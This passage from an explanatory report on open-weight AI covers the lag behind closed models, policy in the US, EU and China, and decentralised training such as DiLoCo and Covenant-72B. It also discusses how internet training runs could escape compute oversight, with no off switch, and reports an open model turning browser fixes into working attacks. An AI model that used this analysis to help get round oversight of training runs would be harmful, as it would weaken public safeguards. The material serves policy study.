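Open weights also make outside scrutiny possible. Much of what is known about emergent misalignment and filtering comes from models that researchers could examine directly, and *Deep Ignorance* released its models so that others could do the same. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a fixed set of weights years later, whereas a company may change or retire a hosted model without warning. UK AISI and CAISI studied closed American models with the safeguards off, but most academics can't get such access.

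Competition is the benefit that most users notice. Kimi K3 costs about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of similar general ability. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the Chinese share of business use rose from 4.5 per cent at the beginning of 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT. OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to try new models, so the share elsewhere is probably lower. Open models also serve needs that no large company would bother with. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves for East African farmers who have no phone signal. These examples are real, though Mozilla campaigns for open models and naturally picks attractive ones.

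However, a mistaken release cannot be undone. How much this should count depends on the worst thing the model can do. For fraud, spam and most hacking, the harm comes in many separate incidents and society can adapt over time, so the benefits of release seem to outweigh it. For a model that could guide a trained scientist to a contagious pathogen, the harm from one bad outcome might exceed all the benefits. This suggests being strict about biology, where filtering also works best and affects ordinary users least.

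### The lag behind closed models

Open models have always followed closed ones, and the delay gives defenders some time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay for each important open model. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on the same index to when the open model's weights became public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Other leading releases were mostly two to six months behind. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 175. These figures are measured at release, when each model's gap is smallest. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and no stronger open model had appeared.

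Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the figure for private questions may be closer to the truth.

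| Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

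Open models are unlikely to catch up with closed models as soon as Mozilla's figures imply. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, and that closed models now handle tasks 1.74 times as long. At those rates the gap would close in about 11 months. But open developers learn a lot from closed models, partly by training on their answers, and it is hard to overtake a competitor by copying it. ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a translation of a satirical Chinese blog that strongly favours open models, concedes that Chinese developers still trail and that the only dispute is whether they are four or six months behind.

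In theory, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to fix their software. A company releases a closed model that is unusually good at finding security flaws and watches who uses it. Defenders run it on their own software and fix what it finds, so the easy flaws are gone by the time anyone can download a model as good. If the owners of half the remaining vulnerable machines install a given fix each month, about 23 per cent of the machines would still be exposed after 64 days, but less than 2 per cent after 175 days. Three or four extra months of lag can therefore greatly reduce the number of exposed machines.

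A security fix can itself help an attacker. The makers of the Firefox browser publish a fix's code some time before ordinary users receive the update, and the code reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, another open model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker therefore only has to build an attack from the fix before users install the update, even if his open model is weaker than the closed model that discovered the flaw. This leaves defenders with days instead of months. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it is probably one of the cheapest improvements available to software makers.

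A lag of three or four months helps defenders much less in biology. Nobody can develop, test and distribute a new vaccine in that time, or train hospitals to recognise an unfamiliar disease. It is also too short to replace vulnerable cryptography, which OpenAI and Anthropic expect will take them until the first half of 2027. For cryptography, defenders have somewhat more time than the table suggests, because Raschka measures the lag from when a closed model goes on sale, and the models that found those weaknesses have not gone on sale.

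The average lag can also be a poor guide to any particular skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability, but it had managed none of the most serious browser attacks, which leading models achieved about half the time. A conclusion in July that open models were far behind in hacking would have been out of date by October, when Moonshot's own score rose from 33 to 81 per cent in one release.

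Developers can add to the lag by offering a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, which would have left Moonshot four days to reconsider if they had found something alarming. @IT notes that developers across the industry are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, although their reasons are increasingly commercial. An open developer that gave independent testers two or three months with a model before releasing its weights would lose some customers, but would give defenders about as much extra time as the lag itself.

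### Policy in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open-weight models and recommended monitoring their risks instead. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that other countries would build on American rather than Chinese technology.

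The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 tested that policy. Within a week, the White House was threatening sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Its main complaint was theft. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covert, industrial-scale training on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Officials also worried about hacking and about losing the American lead. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes proposals to put the Chinese developers on trade blacklists or to warn companies against using their products. It adds that the government's unpredictable decisions about who could use Fable and its OpenAI rival were driving customers towards the Chinese models.

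The industry objected at once. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter against restrictions on open models. Signatories included Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, and Google and OpenAI joined a day later. The letter had 235 signatories by the weekend and eventually more than 270. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Anthropic has consistently argued that open models lack adequate guardrails against misuse in hacking and biology. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have a financial interest in the debate, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models.

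A ban on American companies using Kimi K3 would have done very little to stop hostile groups from using the model, and makes more sense as trade policy. Lawful businesses, including those that use it for defence, would have had to stop using it, while anyone prepared to break the law could still have downloaded a copy from abroad.

The European Union's AI Act regulates developers. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, but waives part of this requirement for models that anyone may freely use, modify and share. The waiver does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must test for dangerous capabilities, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine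 them, and it can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. A recall would stop official distribution in Europe but would not remove existing copies, so the duty to test before release matters most. The Act does not apply to purely military systems, so it would not cover a European equivalent of ChatBIT.

China supports open weights more actively than either. The government wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030 and treats open models as one way to get there. It backs Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI through measures that include a state fund of about $8 billion, according to @IT. Open models win foreign users and allies for Chinese companies that have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. A blogger whom ChinaTalk translated thinks that Kimi K3 escaped a ban only because it was open, which gave many American companies an interest in defending it.

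In October 2026, however, Beijing published draft export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict AI tools that help discover vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. The draft appeared about a week before Moonshot announced its filtered model. A company can't retrain a model of that size in a week, so the draft is very unlikely to have prompted the filtering, though Moonshot may have anticipated it.

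The draft was written for tools, and it is uncertain whether officials would apply it to a general model that is also good at hacking. If they did, posting the weights on a public website would count as exporting them to every country, and Chinese developers would need an agreed level of ability below which they could publish. Moonshot would have to persuade a regulator that 81 per cent was below that level.

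## Training AI across many computers on the internet

A regulator can at least find Moonshot, a company with an address. If thousands of strangers trained a model together on computers in dozens of countries, nobody would know whom to contact. A music-sharing program led members of the Extropians list to argue about that possibility in April 2002.

### Kazaa's spare computing power

The program was Kazaa, and it came with extra software from Brilliant Digital Entertainment (BDE). By accepting the licence, users gave BDE the right to use their computers' idle processing power and storage without payment. BDE planned to sell this capacity to businesses. A press report of the time, *KaZaA users brace for hijack*, put the number of computers at more than a million.

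Robert Bradbury (2002), in *SECURITY*, told the mailing list that companies acting in their own interest could in this way spread "the vehicle for the development of rogue AIs". Anyone who broke into BDE's network would have millions of machines to use. Samantha Atkins, another list member, was not frightened by millions of computers without a workable plan for building an AI, especially given the long communication delays between the computers.

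Bradbury replied that BDE had 16.2 million shares at about 35 cents each, so someone could buy the whole company for less than $6 million and gain access to perhaps $1 billion worth of computers. Bradbury knew people who could easily afford that and might like an obedient AI that remade the world to suit them. Leitl thought Kazaa hardly mattered because a small group of competent hackers could take over most online computers anyway.

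Atkins still wanted to hear how anyone would turn the machines into a superintelligence. Atkins wrote that a very good team with a well-designed seed AI might do something with them, but the delays would keep the result from being impressive. Leitl replied that many tasks don't need constant contact. In Folding@home, where volunteers' computers simulated proteins, a machine worked for about a day and then connected briefly. He added that the more of the work each machine does internally, the less it has to exchange with the others.

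Leitl had identified the principle that made internet training possible 20 years later, but Atkins was right about 2002. Bradbury estimated the network's capacity at about one petaflop, or 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which was also the threshold for Hibbard's proposed regulation. At that speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 3,200 years.

In May a worm spread through Kazaa, and Bradbury claimed to have been proved right. Atkins said a simple worm was a long way from a superhuman AI. Within hours Bradbury conceded that the worm was less serious than it had first seemed, because it infected only the computers of people who ran a corrupted file.

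### Why ordinary connections are too slow

During training, a model processes a batch of text, and the computer works out a small change to each weight that would have improved the model's predictions. Developers speed this up by giving many chips a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The chips have to combine their changes before the next step, or the copies will diverge. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the chips update each other several times a second.

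Data centres link their computers with special cables, which commonly carry 400 gigabits a second or more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits a second, several thousand times slower. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 updates to train. Over home connections, exchanging each update would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

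### How DiLoCo works

At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that the copies can safely drift apart for a while. The name stands for distributed low-communication training, and the method has five steps:

1. Every site gets the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, usually 500.
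3. Each site compares its new weights with the ones it started from and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences and uses the average to update the shared model, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates.
5. Every site gets the updated model and begins again.

If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round, and θ<sub>*i*</sub> for the weights that site *i* has at the end of it, the average difference across *k* sites is

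Δ = (1/*k*) Σ (θ − θ<sub>*i*</sub>).

With eight sites, this worked slightly better than exchanging changes at every step with the same amount of data and computation. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02 instead of 15.30. Exchanging half as often, every 1,000 steps, worsened the results only a little. But the largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

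For example, if a model has 10 billion parameters stored at 32 bits (four bytes) each, a site has to upload 40 gigabytes each time it shares its changes. For a training run of 100,000 steps, the table shows the effect of sharing every 500 steps, and of also rounding each number to 8 bits.

| Method | Exchanges | Each site uploads | Upload time at 60 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share after every step | 100,000 | 4,000 terabytes | About 17 years |
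| Share every 500 steps | 200 | 8 terabytes | About 12 days |
| Share every 500 steps, at 8 bits | 200 | 2 terabytes | About 3 days |

Developers have since made the messages much smaller. In the run that produced Covenant-72B, each site sent only its largest changes, coarsely rounded, and saved the remainder for later rounds. This made each message about 146 times smaller.

The method becomes less efficient as more sites join, because each one updates the model in a slightly different direction. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one in a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

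DiLoCo also requires every site to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Some developers therefore split the model so each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the computation each one does, so slow connections are less of a problem for larger models. Leitl had made nearly the same point about machines that do more of their work internally.

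Training by trial and reward is easier to spread across many computers. Each machine can work on problems separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, and send its attempts to a smaller group of machines that uses them to train the model.

### The runs so far

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 H100 chips at 14 sites. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging their changes to the model. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, about level with a model from the same period that has 1.5 billion.

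Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing 32-billion-parameter model, through trial and reward, on more than 800 machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model, though training over the internet may not have been the cause. The company then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional centralised set-up.

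Nous Research, another start-up, has a network called Psyche. After its first training run, the company's Consilience model, with 40 billion parameters, scored no better than guessing on a broad multiple-choice exam. Nous has had more success improving existing models. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company further trained an open model of 36 billion parameters entirely on Psyche, and that the result nearly matched its own earlier model of 70 billion. The machines were in data centres rather than people's homes.

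*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run, measured by computation, reported as completed over the internet by late 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and participants earned rewards for useful work through a blockchain, a public shared record. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of about 17 in each round. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in 2023 on nearly twice as much text.

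| Model | Parameters | Text in tokens | Participants | Operations | Exam score (guessing gives 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 32.7 |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | About 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 67.1 |
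| Llama 2 70B, for comparison | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta alone | About 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.6 |

Two other companies say they have trained larger models. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, and that it was now retraining it in public and would release the weights. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a 100-billion-parameter model split among 48 chips in five American data centres. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used roughly a seven-hundredth of the computation in Covenant-72B, so it tested the network but did not produce a useful model.

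Pluralis comes closest to what Bradbury imagined, because its networks include gaming cards in people's homes. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips. But the dashboard for a later run showed Pluralis supplying 92 per cent of the computing power and outside contributors 8 per cent. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter model from September 2026, which took about 1 per cent as much computation as Covenant-72B.

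### The distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as Grok 4. It also found that the computation used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

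Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like the original GPT-4. A comparison with Bitcoin gives a higher estimate. Its network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips could pay for a training run as large as today's biggest. However, Bitcoin pays its participants in something they can sell immediately.

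The runs of 2026 support that view. Nobody has reported one larger than Covenant-72B since March, and later runs with published figures were much smaller. However, a thousandfold gap may exaggerate the difference. Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most of its 2026 models, so the gap with those models is at most about two hundredfold. A network would still need Anthropic's methods to get a comparable model with that much computation.

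### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters mainly want AI that doesn't depend on a few companies. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of smaller actors could train capable models if each could work on a piece small enough for a consumer machine. Such a network might also keep publishing its weights if the companies that now release open models stopped. Kryś and colleagues add that owners of private data, such as records from cars, could train on it without handing it over, which might produce models better suited to local needs.

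In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), the investor Jake Brukhman predicts that the long-term winner of the AI race may not be a country. He points out that people have already paid for their gaming cards, and that a network can use cheap electricity wherever it is. He also says that every major objection to the approach has been overcome, which is hard to reconcile with Pluralis supplying 92 per cent of its own run.

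The independence is only partial so far. A participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz, whose company competes with Covenant, says these cost about $50 an hour to rent and that hardly anyone could join on those terms. Even so, a group of 70 participants who publish their results is a real alternative to a single company that doesn't publish, and Hibbard would have approved of a design that outsiders can inspect.

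### Whether a hostile group could use such a network

Suppose a cult as large as Aum Shinrikyo had all 10,000 members run a gaming card continuously for 100 days. If each card had a top speed of 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and achieved about 20 per cent of it, as Pluralis' network does, they would complete about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. After Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites, this would be equivalent to about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a data centre. The resulting model would be somewhat weaker than Covenant-72B and far weaker than one the cult could download in an afternoon.

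It would also have to tell 10,000 people to take part. Aum's leaders kept their weapons work to about a dozen people, and even that group left plenty of evidence. Renting the machines would be simpler for a rich cult. At Cruz's price, renting 17 sites for about 80 days, roughly what Covenant-72B took, would cost around $1.6 million, which Aum could have afforded.

A violent movement would find it harder than a start-up to recruit strangers. It would have to pay them or hide its purpose, and if anyone can join, so can police and opponents. Covenant's developers could count participants afterwards from its blockchain, which anyone can read, though it identifies accounts rather than people. Opponents can also attack the run. When Macrocosmos opened its network to everyone in June 2025, overload and hostile participants brought it down almost immediately.

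Covenant dealt with this by scoring contributions. A checking program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model's predictions on small samples of text, ignored bad changes, and limited how much any single participant could alter the model. A hostile project could use the same protection against saboteurs. But the score measures how well the model predicts text, and the developers did not design it to detect a hostile participant who joins someone else's project to slant the model's politics.

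A group that hijacked computers, as Bradbury feared, would not need to recruit volunteers. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency. But mining is much better suited to scattered machines than training is, because each machine can mine alone, and few home computers have a graphics card powerful enough to train a large model.

A movement would probably most realistically use distributed training to improve a model it has downloaded, with supporters lending their machines for reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 shows that hundreds of machines can cooperate on this, but also that an experienced company may gain little from it. A group that only wants a model to write propaganda can fine-tune one on a single rented machine.

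### What rules about data centres would miss

Leitl expected large AI projects to be easy to notice, and most proposals for overseeing AI still rely on that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training over the internet keeps growing, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

For now, training runs over the internet are too small to reach the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would have fallen below both even if one company had trained it in a single building. The developers also published their names and results, so no one had to detect the run.

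That could change if governments imposed strict limits and someone wealthy wanted to break them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study, concludes that a well-funded AI developer could in principle exceed the legal thresholds without a large data centre, though at a much higher cost. A very rich cult might be able to pay for a run above the EU's threshold, though probably not above California's, and it would still need experienced engineers. Rahman recommends that governments keep records of who owns AI chips, reward whistleblowers, and use inspections and ordinary intelligence work. These measures don't depend on finding a large data centre, and they resemble Leitl's 2002 proposals to track hardware purchases and researchers.

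A government can stop a company's training run by ordering it to turn off its data centre, but Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without any central control would have no off switch. Every training network still had some central control when they wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B's training still depended on a central checking program and on storage from the American company Cloudflare, so a court could have interrupted it.

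A finished model is harder to control than a training run. For open models that people run on their own machines, *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that rules about chips are the only technical option left. Such rules are practical for expensive data-centre chips, which come from a few manufacturers and provide most of the world's AI computing power. Extending them to gaming cards would mean registering millions of players to monitor networks that still produce weaker models than the ones anyone can download.
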